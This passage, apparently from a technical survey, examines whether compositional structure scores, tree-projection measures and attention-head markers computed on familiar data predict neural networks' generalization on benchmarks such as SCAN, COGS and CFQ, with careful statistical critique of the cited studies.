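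This is consistent with the converse proved by Uselis and colleagues, because the leak appears only when the embeddings aren't exactly factorized. It also explains why classification can hide the problem. Suppose a kernel model must name the colour after training on three of the four objects, and objects with nothing in common have a similarity of zero. Training objects score 1. The missing object scores 2S² / (1 − 2S²), which is 1 at S = 0.5, 0.47 at S = 0.4 and 0.09 at S = 0.2. The model always names the right colour, but the lower the score, the less noise is needed to change its answer.

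Larger networks had the same problem. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks to add values assigned to handwritten digits, the outputs for new pairs were again too small by a roughly constant factor. The outputs shrank less when training included more pairs and when the digits were farther apart in the image, which made the networks encode them more separately. The formula predicted the trends but not the exact values, partly because these networks change their representations as they learn.

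The theory worked less well for disentangled image models. Across 1,800 models trained on dSprites, a higher S wasn't associated with smaller errors on addition. These models' representations only partly satisfied the theory's assumption that similarity depends on the number of shared parts.

### When a less separate code works better

Naming colours and shapes requires only separate concepts, but other tasks require combining them. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, a cue determines which of two features decides the answer. In an example with coloured shapes, the rule might be to accept red objects when the cue is "colour" and circles when the cue is "shape". Blue circles are missing from training:

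| Object | Right answer, cue "colour" | Right answer, cue "shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Accept | Accept |
| Red triangle | Accept | Reject |
| Blue triangle | Reject | Reject |
| Blue circle (held out) | Reject | Accept |

A model can get two thirds of the training cases right by looking only at the cue, accepting everything for "colour" and rejecting everything for "shape". It can then memorize the rest. But on blue circles, this shortcut gives the wrong answer for both cues.

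The actual task had six values for each feature, three in each category. On the hardest version, which left out a quarter of the feature combinations as in the table, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all scored worse than chance on the missing combinations. They scored better than chance when fewer combinations were missing, which also made the shortcut less successful on the training data. For example, leaving out only the combinations of two values of one feature with two values of the other reduced the shortcut's success from two thirds to nine sixteenths.

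Kernel models succeeded on the hardest version only if they encoded pairs of parts strongly relative to single parts. The useful pairs are cue with colour and cue with shape, which both occur in training. A purely additive code has no features for these pairs, so a linear readout can't learn the rule even on the training data. Scoring models by how separately they encode the parts would therefore rank them in the wrong order on this task. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to the task and network design could explain why studies disagree about the value of disentanglement.

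### Why entangled codes can still generalize

The necessity theorem applies only to representations that feed directly into a linear readout. If a decoder has nonlinear layers, Uselis and colleagues count those layers as part of the encoder and apply the theorem to the last layer before the readout.

In the lamp code that used exclusive-or, the first symbol gives the state of the left lamp, and the second is 1 if the lamps differ. As points in a plane, the messages with the right lamp on are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those with it off are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear readout can't recover the state of the right lamp. But a nonlinear layer can compute whether the two symbols differ, which gives the right lamp's state. If that layer outputs the states of both lamps, its outputs for the four situations are the corners of a square. The message still has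 a low structure score, even though the next layer is perfectly factorized.

The receivers in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments were nonlinear and trained together with their senders, so a message with a posdis of 0.05 could still produce a well-structured representation inside the receiver. Even a well-structured representation isn't strictly necessary, because the receiver had to generalize from only one training set. The theorem would apply if many new linear readouts, trained on different subsets of the objects, had to succeed and agree. Researchers could test whether they do by freezing the receiver up to its last layer and training such readouts.

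A decoder that changes its own representation can also learn tasks that are impossible for a kernel model, whose representation is fixed. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, the model learned that A is equivalent to B and B to C, and then had to infer that A is equivalent to C. Kernel models failed on the new pairs, but networks that learned new features succeeded. Individual units in these networks developed identical weights for equivalent items, so a unit that had learned about A and B also responded correctly to A and C. The inputs did not indicate which items were equivalent, so a structure score computed on them could not have predicted this success.

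## Does internal structure predict scores on systematic-generalization benchmarks?

Networks with more structured representations have tended to score higher on benchmarks made of sentences and commands, but the evidence is limited. The most direct test compared ten small transformers that answered about one question in thirteen correctly. A study of 47 large language models found a stronger correlation, but it measured neither compositional structure nor out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization.

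### Four benchmarks

Systematic generalization means handling new combinations of known words and rules. In each of the four main benchmarks, a network must produce a formal translation of an English input. The SLOG sentence below is an invented example of one of that benchmark's categories.

| Benchmark | Sample input | Required output | What the tests hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN (2018) | "jump twice and turn left" | JUMP JUMP LTURN | Most uses of one word or phrase, or all long action sequences |
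| COGS (2020) | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | A logical formula: an eating event, with the hedgehog as eater and the cake as the thing eaten | Familiar words in new roles, and a few new sentence structures |
| CFQ (2020) | "Who directed Elysium?" | A database query for people who directed that film | Combinations of familiar parts |
| SLOG (2023) | "The cake that Emma baked burned" | A logical formula | 17 kinds of new sentence structure |

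In SCAN's random split, researchers withhold up to 99% of the commands from training, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) describes. In the best-known SCAN test, a network learns "run twice" and "walk left" but sees "jump" only on its own, and then has to carry out "jump twice". The length split trains on short action sequences and tests on longer ones.

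COGS has 21 categories of test sentence. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of them combine familiar words and familiar structures in new ways. For example, "hedgehog" might always be the subject in training and the object in testing. The other three require a new structure. SLOG tests more new structures, with categories for deeper nesting, phrases attached in new positions, and questions. CFQ uses the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits described earlier.

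### Early failures and recent scores

Standard networks did badly at first. The best LSTM or transformer in the original COGS experiments scored 35%. On CFQ, Keysers and colleagues found that the accuracy of three architectures fell steeply as compound divergence rose. In the first SLOG results, the best transformer scored 40.6%, compared with 70.8% for a parser designed around grammatical structure.

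Pretrained language models do much better on some of these tests. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on each benchmark's training set. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training rewards the good ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right, using the better of two reward schemes:

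| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Llama, plus reinforcement learning | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen, plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

The COGS scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 21 categories of equal size, 18 lexical and three structural, so a model that passed every lexical test and failed every structural one would score 86%.

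The SCAN length scores understate what the models can do. Llama's best version included 98% of the required kinds of action and got 92% of the positions in the action pattern right, but only 23% of its answers were entirely correct. Ordinary fine-tuning scored about half that. But when Fu and Liu let each version answer ten times, both produced a correct answer for about 24% of the commands. Reinforcement learning had mainly made the model more likely to give its correct answer first. A benchmark score therefore depends on both how a model represents the input and how it chooses its output, while most structure scores measure only the representation.

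Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. SCAN is solvable, and *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on it for a specialised architecture trained on randomly generated grammars. But *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that near-perfect scores have required either extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to scale beyond such benchmarks. A grammar-learning system from 2021 solved SCAN perfectly but had very low accuracy on naturally occurring questions.

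As with the pretrained image encoders, the held-out combinations may not be new to the models, because Llama and Qwen were pretrained on large amounts of text about who directed and produced films. Networks trained from scratch give a cleaner test of recombination, although they score far lower.

### Turning vectors into symbols

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on SLOG and on MCD2, which they call the hardest CFQ split. Each network had a two-layer encoder, which turned each input word into a vector with 64, 128 or 256 coordinates, and a one-layer decoder, which wrote the formula or query. As in their emergent-language experiment, they wanted to measure how regular the code was, so they first had to turn the vectors into symbols.

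They cut the range of each coordinate into bins of equal width and recorded which bin each vector fell into. They could then calculate entropies for each coordinate, average them over all coordinates and divide by the maximum possible value. This gave four measures:

- **Information** is the entropy of all the vectors, H(Y). It is high when the vectors spread evenly over the bins.
- **Variation** is the entropy that remains when the label is known, H(Y|label), averaged over labels. A label can be a word, a part of speech such as "noun", or a pair of neighbouring words.
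- **Regularity** is H(Y) − H(Y|label), or how much the label reveals about the vector.
- **Disentanglement** is the degree to which the vectors for one label occupy different bins from all the others. For two distributions P and Q, it is H((P + Q)/2) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2.

Suppose one coordinate has four bins, and the only words are "film" and "actor", which are equally common. "Film" falls equally often into the first two bins and "actor" into the last two. The vectors use all four bins equally, so information is 1 (2 bits out of a possible 2). Knowing the word leaves two equally likely bins, so variation and regularity are both 0.5. Disentanglement is 1 because the two words never share a bin.

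Now suppose that "film" always falls into the first bin after "the" and the second bin after "a". The word pair then determines the bin exactly, and variation for pairs is 0. These are Conklin and Smith's averages for the middle-sized networks at the end of training:

| | CFQ, words | CFQ, word pairs | SLOG, words | SLOG, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.754 |
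| Regularity | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| Disentanglement | 0.196 | 0.241 | 0.353 | 0.373 |

The published regularity of word pairs matches the variation for words minus the variation for pairs, which is 0.900 − 0.837 = 0.063 for CFQ. The same holds for SLOG to within rounding. The formula above would instead give 0.953 − 0.837 = 0.116 for CFQ. The published figure therefore seems to measure how much knowing a neighbouring word helps predict the vector once the word itself is known, and so how consistently the network encodes context.

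The method examines one coordinate at a time, so, like posdis, it misses information that two coordinates carry only jointly, a limit Conklin and Smith acknowledge. Stretching or shifting single coordinates doesn't affect the scores, but rotating the axes can, even though a linear readout can undo a rotation. Conklin and Smith's description of their estimator as unaffected by linear transformations is therefore too broad.

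### Ten runs on CFQ

Conklin and Smith compared ten runs of the middle-sized network on CFQ to find out which representations generalize best. They computed the disentanglement and regularity scores on the training set, so the test questions could not influence them. Runs with higher disentanglement of word pairs were more accurate on the held-out questions (r = 0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation between accuracy and the regularity of word pairs was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

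Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The z conversion used earlier for the emergent-language results gives a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.65:

1. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to z = 0.775.
2. With ten runs, the standard error of z is 1/√7, or 0.378, so the interval for z is 0.775 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or 0.034 to 1.516.
3. Converting back gives correlations from 0.03 to 0.91.

The data are therefore compatible with almost no relationship and with a nearly perfect one. The interval for regularity runs from −0.03 to 0.90.

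Conklin and Smith also tried several measures. Information doesn't depend on the labels, but the other three measures each have a version for words, parts of speech and word pairs, which makes ten scores per network. For brevity, the paper reports those with the clearest effect on performance. If ten independent scores were unrelated to accuracy, at least one would reach p = 0.04 about a third of the time. The real scores overlap, which lowers this figure, but the study also used three network sizes and two datasets, which gave it more chances to find a correlation.

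Word pairs in particular may plausibly matter because the CFQ test puts known words into new contexts, and a decoder may decode an unfamiliar context more easily if the familiar ones form tight, separate clusters. The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on familiar data by about step 1,000, but accuracy on the held-out questions didn't begin to rise until some 10,000 steps later. In his thesis, Conklin notes that this rise closely coincided with increases in the regularity and disentanglement of word pairs, which fits the clustering explanation. But the networks were also compressing their representations during this period, so the timing can't show which change helped.

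The low accuracy is a more serious problem than the uncertainty. The ten runs averaged 7.6% on the held-out questions, with a 95% interval of 0.4 points either way, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.6 points. At a correlation of 0.65, a run with disentanglement one standard deviation above average would score about 0.4 points higher, or 8.0%. All ten networks failed the test, so the structure score at best predicted small differences between failing networks. Fu and Liu's fine-tuned models scored 74% to 77% on the same split, and this experiment doesn't show whether the correlation would hold at that level.

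Conklin and Smith also trained 100 networks on SLOG, where average accuracy was 27.8%, and compared their structure with training loss, the error that training minimises. Early in training, higher disentanglement was associated with lower loss, with correlations as strong as −0.58 for words and −0.71 for parts of speech. The correlation disappeared after about step 600, as the loss levelled off. The paper doesn't report how structure correlated with held-out accuracy across these networks, although this larger sample would have allowed a more precise estimate. A correlation of 0.65 across 100 networks would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.75.

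Across network sizes, whether greater disentanglement went with better generalization depended on the label used to measure it. Larger networks generalized better on both datasets. Their word pairs were more disentangled than those of smaller networks, but their single words and parts of speech were less so.

### Tree-like computation

Words and word pairs leave out the nesting of phrases, which is central to most accounts of compositional meaning. In "red apples are delicious", "red" and "apples" first combine into a phrase, which then combines with the rest. A transformer doesn't have to work this way, because attention can pass information between any two words. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a score for how closely a transformer's computation resembles a tree of nested phrases.

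The score relies on the fact that in a tree-like computation, the representation of a phrase doesn't depend on anything outside the phrase. Murty and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the whole sentence and pool the vectors for a phrase such as "red apples".
2. Run it again with attention blocked, so that these words can't draw on the rest of the sentence. The block can start after a chosen layer.
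3. Measure the distance between the two results. A small distance means that the surrounding sentence makes little difference.
4. Repeat this for every possible phrase, and search for the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance.

The tree score compares this total with the average for random trees:

tree score = average total distance for random trees − total distance for the best tree found

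Without the comparison, an encoder that ignored context would look perfectly tree-like, because every distance would be small. Unlike Andreas's tree reconstruction error, this method doesn't require the correct tree for each sentence. Murty and colleagues prove that the smallest total distance is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured approximation to the encoder.

To test how well the score predicts generalization, they trained a four-layer encoder five times on each of two datasets, COGS and GeoQuery (questions about US geography). They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the network, every 1,000 or 500 updates, which gave about 500 checkpoints per dataset. On both datasets, accuracy on new combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score than with accuracy on familiar data. The same was true of a second score, which measured how well the encoder's trees matched the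 correct grammatical ones. All the correlations were significant at p < 0.001.

That p-value greatly overstates the evidence, because the 100 checkpoints come from one run and aren't independent networks. General progress during training can also produce a correlation, as it can in Conklin and Smith's emergent-language experiment, and Murty and colleagues expected positive correlations on COGS for this reason. Accuracy on familiar data tends to level off early, so almost any quantity that keeps rising, including the number of training steps, could track later progress better than that accuracy does.

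The GeoQuery result is harder to dismiss because the four-layer encoder trained on GeoQuery was the only one of eight encoders that didn't become steadily more tree-like during training, so a shared upward trend can't easily explain its correlation. But GeoQuery has only 434 training questions and 334 test questions. On a third dataset, accuracy on familiar data predicted generalization perfectly, so a structure score couldn't improve the prediction.

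The trees often differed from those a linguist would draw. On COGS, they scored 75.6 out of 100 for similarity to the correct trees, but a rule that always groups words from the right would score 75.2. On GeoQuery, the encoder's trees scored 48.0, compared with 69.7 for that rule and 41.0 for random trees.

In a follow-up, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different depths on tasks where two rules fit the training data. One task was to turn statements into questions. For a simple sentence, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works as well as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will run", where only moving the main auxiliary, "will", gives the correct "Will the dog that can bark run?".

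Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths, from 2 to 10 layers. Earlier studies had reported accuracy below 20% on such test sentences, but average accuracy rose to about 80% when training continued long after the networks had mastered familiar sentences. Networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often and had the highest tree scores, which the researchers computed on training examples. Neither the size of the weights nor how narrowly attention focused on a few words predicted which depth would do best.

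This is better evidence than a shared trend over training, because the tree score peaked at the same depth as generalization. But the comparison is small. The researchers plotted scores for only three depths on each of two tasks, so a peak at a random depth would have matched the best depth on both tasks one time in nine. The result helps with choosing a depth, but it doesn't show that the score can distinguish between runs of the same depth. All the networks, including those that failed, learned trees close to the correct grammar, so a roughly correct tree was not enough for generalization.

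The tree score is higher when phrase representations depend less on the surrounding words, while Conklin and Smith's score for word pairs is higher when the model uses context consistently. Both scores can be high if a word's vector depends on its own phrase and little else. Murty and colleagues found some evidence for this in their 2022 experiments. In six of eight encoders, changing another word in the same phrase altered a word's vector more than changing an equally distant word outside the phrase.

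### Preference information in 47 language models

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extended the information-theoretic approach to large language models. Binning takes too much memory for models this large, so they instead scaled each vector to length 1, compared it with 100 random directions and divided it among those directions according to similarity. They then calculated entropies from the resulting distribution and averaged them over the model's layers.

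They compared several scores with average performance on six benchmarks, across 47 models from six families whose weights are public:

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with benchmark performance |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Information about the input token (a word or piece of a word) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | Information about the token to be predicted | 0.08 |
| Optimality | Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
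| Preference information | Information about whether human raters would prefer a response | 0.76 |

Conklin and colleagues measured preference information using 10,000 samples from a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The score is high if the model's vectors for preferred responses differ systematically from those for rejected ones. The correlation of 0.76 across 47 models has a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.86, far narrower than the interval for ten runs on CFQ. The interval across models should be somewhat wider in practice, because models from one family share much of their design and training data.

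Preference information concerns a single yes-or-no distinction, which a model could encode without building anything from reusable parts, so it isn't compositional structure. Conklin and colleagues also note that the preferred responses in their data are often more relevant or more correct. A model whose representations separate correct answers from incorrect ones would naturally do well on tests scored on correctness.

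Their results for local context are more relevant to this question. In better-performing models, a smaller share of the information was about single tokens and a larger share was about sequences of two to four tokens. This resembles the finding about word pairs on CFQ, but the models compared here differ in almost every way. The researchers checked whether parameter count could explain the main correlations, but differences in training could still explain them. For example, the Pythia models were trained on about 7.5% as much text as the OLMo 2 models of similar size and perform much worse.

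High benchmark performance is also different from OOD generalization. The six benchmarks cover expert knowledge, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, several kinds of reasoning and following precise instructions. A model can fail a chemistry question because it never learned the relevant fact, however well it can recombine parts. It can also succeed because its training data contained a very similar question. The 47 models learned from different data, so a question could resemble one model's training data but not another's.

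Conklin and colleagues computed complexity, expressivity and optimality on ordinary web text, without using the benchmarks. This makes the scores more useful as predictors, because they can be calculated without the test questions, but it doesn't make the benchmarks out-of-distribution for the models. The link with performance also depends on the task. Optimality had almost no correlation with instruction following (0.07), and the correlation for preference information fell to 0.39.

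A direct test of OOD generalization would also need each model's accuracy on familiar data, since a model that is better at everything will score higher on new questions too. CFQ allows this comparison and controls how the combinations in its held-out questions differ from those in training. For networks trained from scratch, a score of 7.6% on the held-out questions is therefore easier to interpret as a failure to recombine familiar parts than a low score on a general knowledge test.

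## Can structure seen on familiar data forecast behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Structure seen on familiar data can sometimes forecast behaviour on unfamiliar data, at least in small networks. Li and colleagues examined the internals of transformers only on familiar strings, and predicted much better than chance which of two rules each transformer would follow on unfamiliar ones. Ablation showed that an attention pattern can correlate with following a rule and still hinder the model from following it. In experiments on a larger language model, by contrast, the best predictors were variables that the model uses to reach its answers. Neither study used a standard structure score, so both provide only indirect evidence about compositional structure.

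### Why this is the strictest test

In this test, the forecaster examines a network's internals only on in-distribution inputs, then predicts its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs. A developer is in the same position before releasing a model. The test is easier for scores computed partly on held-out combinations, such as the linear-factorization score for image encoders.

A few of the earlier studies met this condition. Denamganaï and Walker computed topsim on training pictures, and Conklin and Smith scored their CFQ networks on the training set. But each of their correlations was based on ten runs, while Li and colleagues trained 270 networks.

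The restriction to familiar data applies only to the network the forecaster is examining. To learn what an internal pattern means, someone usually has to observe how other networks behave on unfamiliar inputs first.

Tests on familiar data can also fail to show how a network will treat unfamiliar data. Eighteen of the 270 networks judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket, accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because they scored at least 99% there and the shortcut gets half of the improper strings wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the shortcut early in training and then learned to override it only on the kind of data they trained on.

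### Two rules for brackets

As described earlier, both a counting rule and a nesting rule fit the training strings, and only the unfamiliar strings separate the two:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `()))()` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(()` | Accept | Reject | Unfamiliar test |

The networks had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and were trained with one of three strengths of weight decay. An attention head is a component that sets how much each position in the input draws on every other position. The researchers trained 15 networks from different random seeds for each of the 18 combinations.

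Depth mattered most to whether a network learned the nesting rule. No one-layer network learned it, two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Only 28 of the 270 networks rejected at least 90% of the unfamiliar strings, as the rule requires, and three rejected them all.

### The sign inside the network

To apply the nesting rule, a network can keep a running count that rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket. In `())(()`, the count goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. It falls below zero at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. The counting rule depends only on the final total, so a network that marks violations is tracking information that only the nesting rule requires.

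The networks output their answer at a marker that ends the string, so the researchers measured how strongly each head attended from that marker to each bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if it attends to every violation more than to any other bracket, or to every violation less than to any other bracket. They call it a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

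Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend more to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise to the other brackets.

In `()))()`, the count ends at −2, so a sign-matching head attends to the last four brackets, which are all violations. In `())(()`, the count ends at 0, so the head attends to everything except the violation. The same happens on every unfamiliar string, because each has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and so its count ends at 0. Of the networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar data, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

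### How well the sign predicts

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that rejected that many had no hierarchical head. Two-layer networks tended to prefer nesting anyway, so the 96% is less impressive than it looks.

The researchers ran a fairer test in the appendix, predicting the behaviour of networks they had not used to fit the predictor. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

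| Information used for the forecast | AUC, random held-out networks | AUC, held-out settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the forecaster did better without looking inside the networks. Depth and weight decay largely determine which rule a network learns, and the forecaster had already seen networks with the same settings. The column also includes the one-layer networks, which had no hierarchical heads and never learned nesting, so any forecast based on heads is correct for them.

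For the second column, the researchers held out all 30 networks that shared one depth and one strength of weight decay. These networks differ only in random seed and in the number of heads per layer, which had no significant effect on the rule, so a forecast from the settings alone had to score near 0.5. The column therefore measures how well forecasts from the internals distinguish networks with nearly identical setups, and 0.73 to 0.75 is a moderate success.

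The general attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns. They include how much attention goes to the last tenth of the string and how big the largest attention weight is, but none of them measures nesting. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on finding tree-like structure, although the hierarchical heads make it easier to understand.

### Questions in English

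Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 six-layer language models that turn statements into questions, the task Murty and colleagues had used to compare depths. In the training sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so only unfamiliar sentences show whether a model moves the first auxiliary or the main one.

Here the predictor was whether a model had a particular kind of attention head in its first three layers. To count, the head had to put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question, on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Its presence predicted behaviour on unfamiliar data with an AUC of 0.76. All the models shared one configuration, so differences in design can't explain this result.

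The published precision and recall imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head (76%) mostly moved the main auxiliary, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it (40%). The difference is real, but a developer who used the head to predict this behaviour would still be wrong about roughly one in four of the models that have it.

Familiar data alone can't justify calling a head "Main Auxiliary-Detecting". The main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences, so a head that finds the main auxiliary can't be told apart from one that finds the first auxiliary. The evidence that the head is related to sentence structure is that models with it more often generalize by structure.

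### A predictor that suppresses what it predicts

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing them should weaken nesting behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions, which erases the attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network intact. This weakened nesting behaviour in networks with violation-detecting heads but strengthened it in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads were therefore suppressing the nesting rule, even though networks that had them were more likely to follow it. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

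One possible reason is that a sign-matching head, by definition, directs attention away from violations in unfamiliar strings, and violations are the only evidence that a string is improper. The researchers propose that such heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on new data.

For this comparison, however, the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening attention tended to weaken nesting for both types. The two groupings differ partly because a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule and suppress it, but not that the pattern visible on familiar strings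 did both.

In the question-forming models, removing the heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. The researchers therefore describe the reversal in the bracket networks as "not a general result but a proof of existence".

Ablating attention in the bracket networks by flattening it lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. The researchers suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for a lost component on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. An ablation that does no harm in tests on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

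### Following the variables a model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about causal analysis in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a given answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, would be correct after the prompts were changed, for example by using a new currency, switching to a new language or adding typos.

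Their methods begin with an algorithm that the model is known or believed to use. For example, to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model only has to work out whether the name that occurs once came first or second. The researchers call this kind of intermediate result a causal variable. They find it by searching the model's activations for directions whose values, when copied from one prompt into another, change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

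**Counterfactual simulation** checks whether the variable still does its job on a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activations that should hold the variable. If the model answers "Mary", the variable should say "first".
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model gets right, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a book to". The normal answer is "Tom", the second name.
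3. Run the familiar prompt again with the saved activations copied in. If they really say "first", the answer should change to "Anna".
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts. The more often the expected answer appears, the more likely it is that the original answer was correct.

**Value probing** takes less computation because it involves no copying. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value. If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong. Neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes, which can be hard to collect.

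The researchers compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last position of the prompt. These are the AUCs for one kind of change in each of the five tasks, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last position | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
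|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Completing a name, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 tests. The price task shows that a method's success on familiar data can be misleading. The probe had a higher AUC than counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts (0.96 against 0.91), but a lower one when the prompts used a new currency (0.63 against 0.86).

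Value probing did much less well, with an average AUC of 0.75 over the ten tests, compared with 0.72 for the simplest confidence score. Knowing where a causal variable is did not guarantee a good forecast, because the result also depended heavily on how the method used the variable.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether causal variables are better predictors by training the same kind of probe on three sets of activations. The average AUC was 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 at the last position and 0.68 on activations outside the causal variables. The advantage over the last position came entirely from the name, fact and price tasks. On the exam and instruction tasks the two were practically equal, probably because the causal variable was at the last position.

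The method is also of limited practical use in the price and name tasks, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out the right answer without looking inside the model. A forecast would be more useful for open-ended tasks, but researchers know less about how models solve those, and in the exam and instruction examples the method did only slightly better than confidence.

### Must a good predictor be a cause?

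Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour, because other features may stop correlating with the answer when the inputs change. The three probes support this. But their results also show that a strong causal role isn't enough. Some variables in early layers had large effects on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake.

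Li and colleagues take the opposite position, which philosophers of science call instrumentalism. In their view, an account of a network's internals is good enough if it predicts behaviour, even if the parts it describes don't produce that behaviour. They cite genetics research that has linked red hair to a different response to painkillers. They add that interventions can also mislead, since editing a gene may disturb unrelated processes.

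Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, using an analogy with medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease long before they understood the mechanism. They looked for comparable markers in image classifiers, using only familiar images. One marker is roughly the number of directions of variation within a class that matter for classification. The other falls when a network compresses each class too much. Networks with higher values of these markers generally had features that transferred better to new object classes, even when their accuracy on familiar images was nearly the same.

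They then applied the markers to published networks with an older and a newer version. For the 14 architectures with a clear verdict, the markers identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). But the markers pointed to the older version for 13 of the 14, and always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%). The markers predicted performance on corrupted images less well, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor there. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) did find geometric measures that predicted accuracy on corrupted images across saved versions of networks, so the choice of measure seems to matter.

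The studies disagree less than they first appear to, because they address different questions. Li and colleagues compare many models and forecast which rule each will follow, without seeing it process any unfamiliar input. Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers are right, using its activations on the unfamiliar prompt itself. Their method therefore monitors a model while it is running rather than forecasting its behaviour before release, and it doesn't pass the strict test.

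This difference also explains how both can be right. The bracket networks show that a causal experiment on familiar data gives little evidence of what a component does on unfamiliar data. Counterfactual simulation avoids the problem by repeating the causal check on each new prompt. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of causal findings that don't carry over. Researchers used a model's activations on chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

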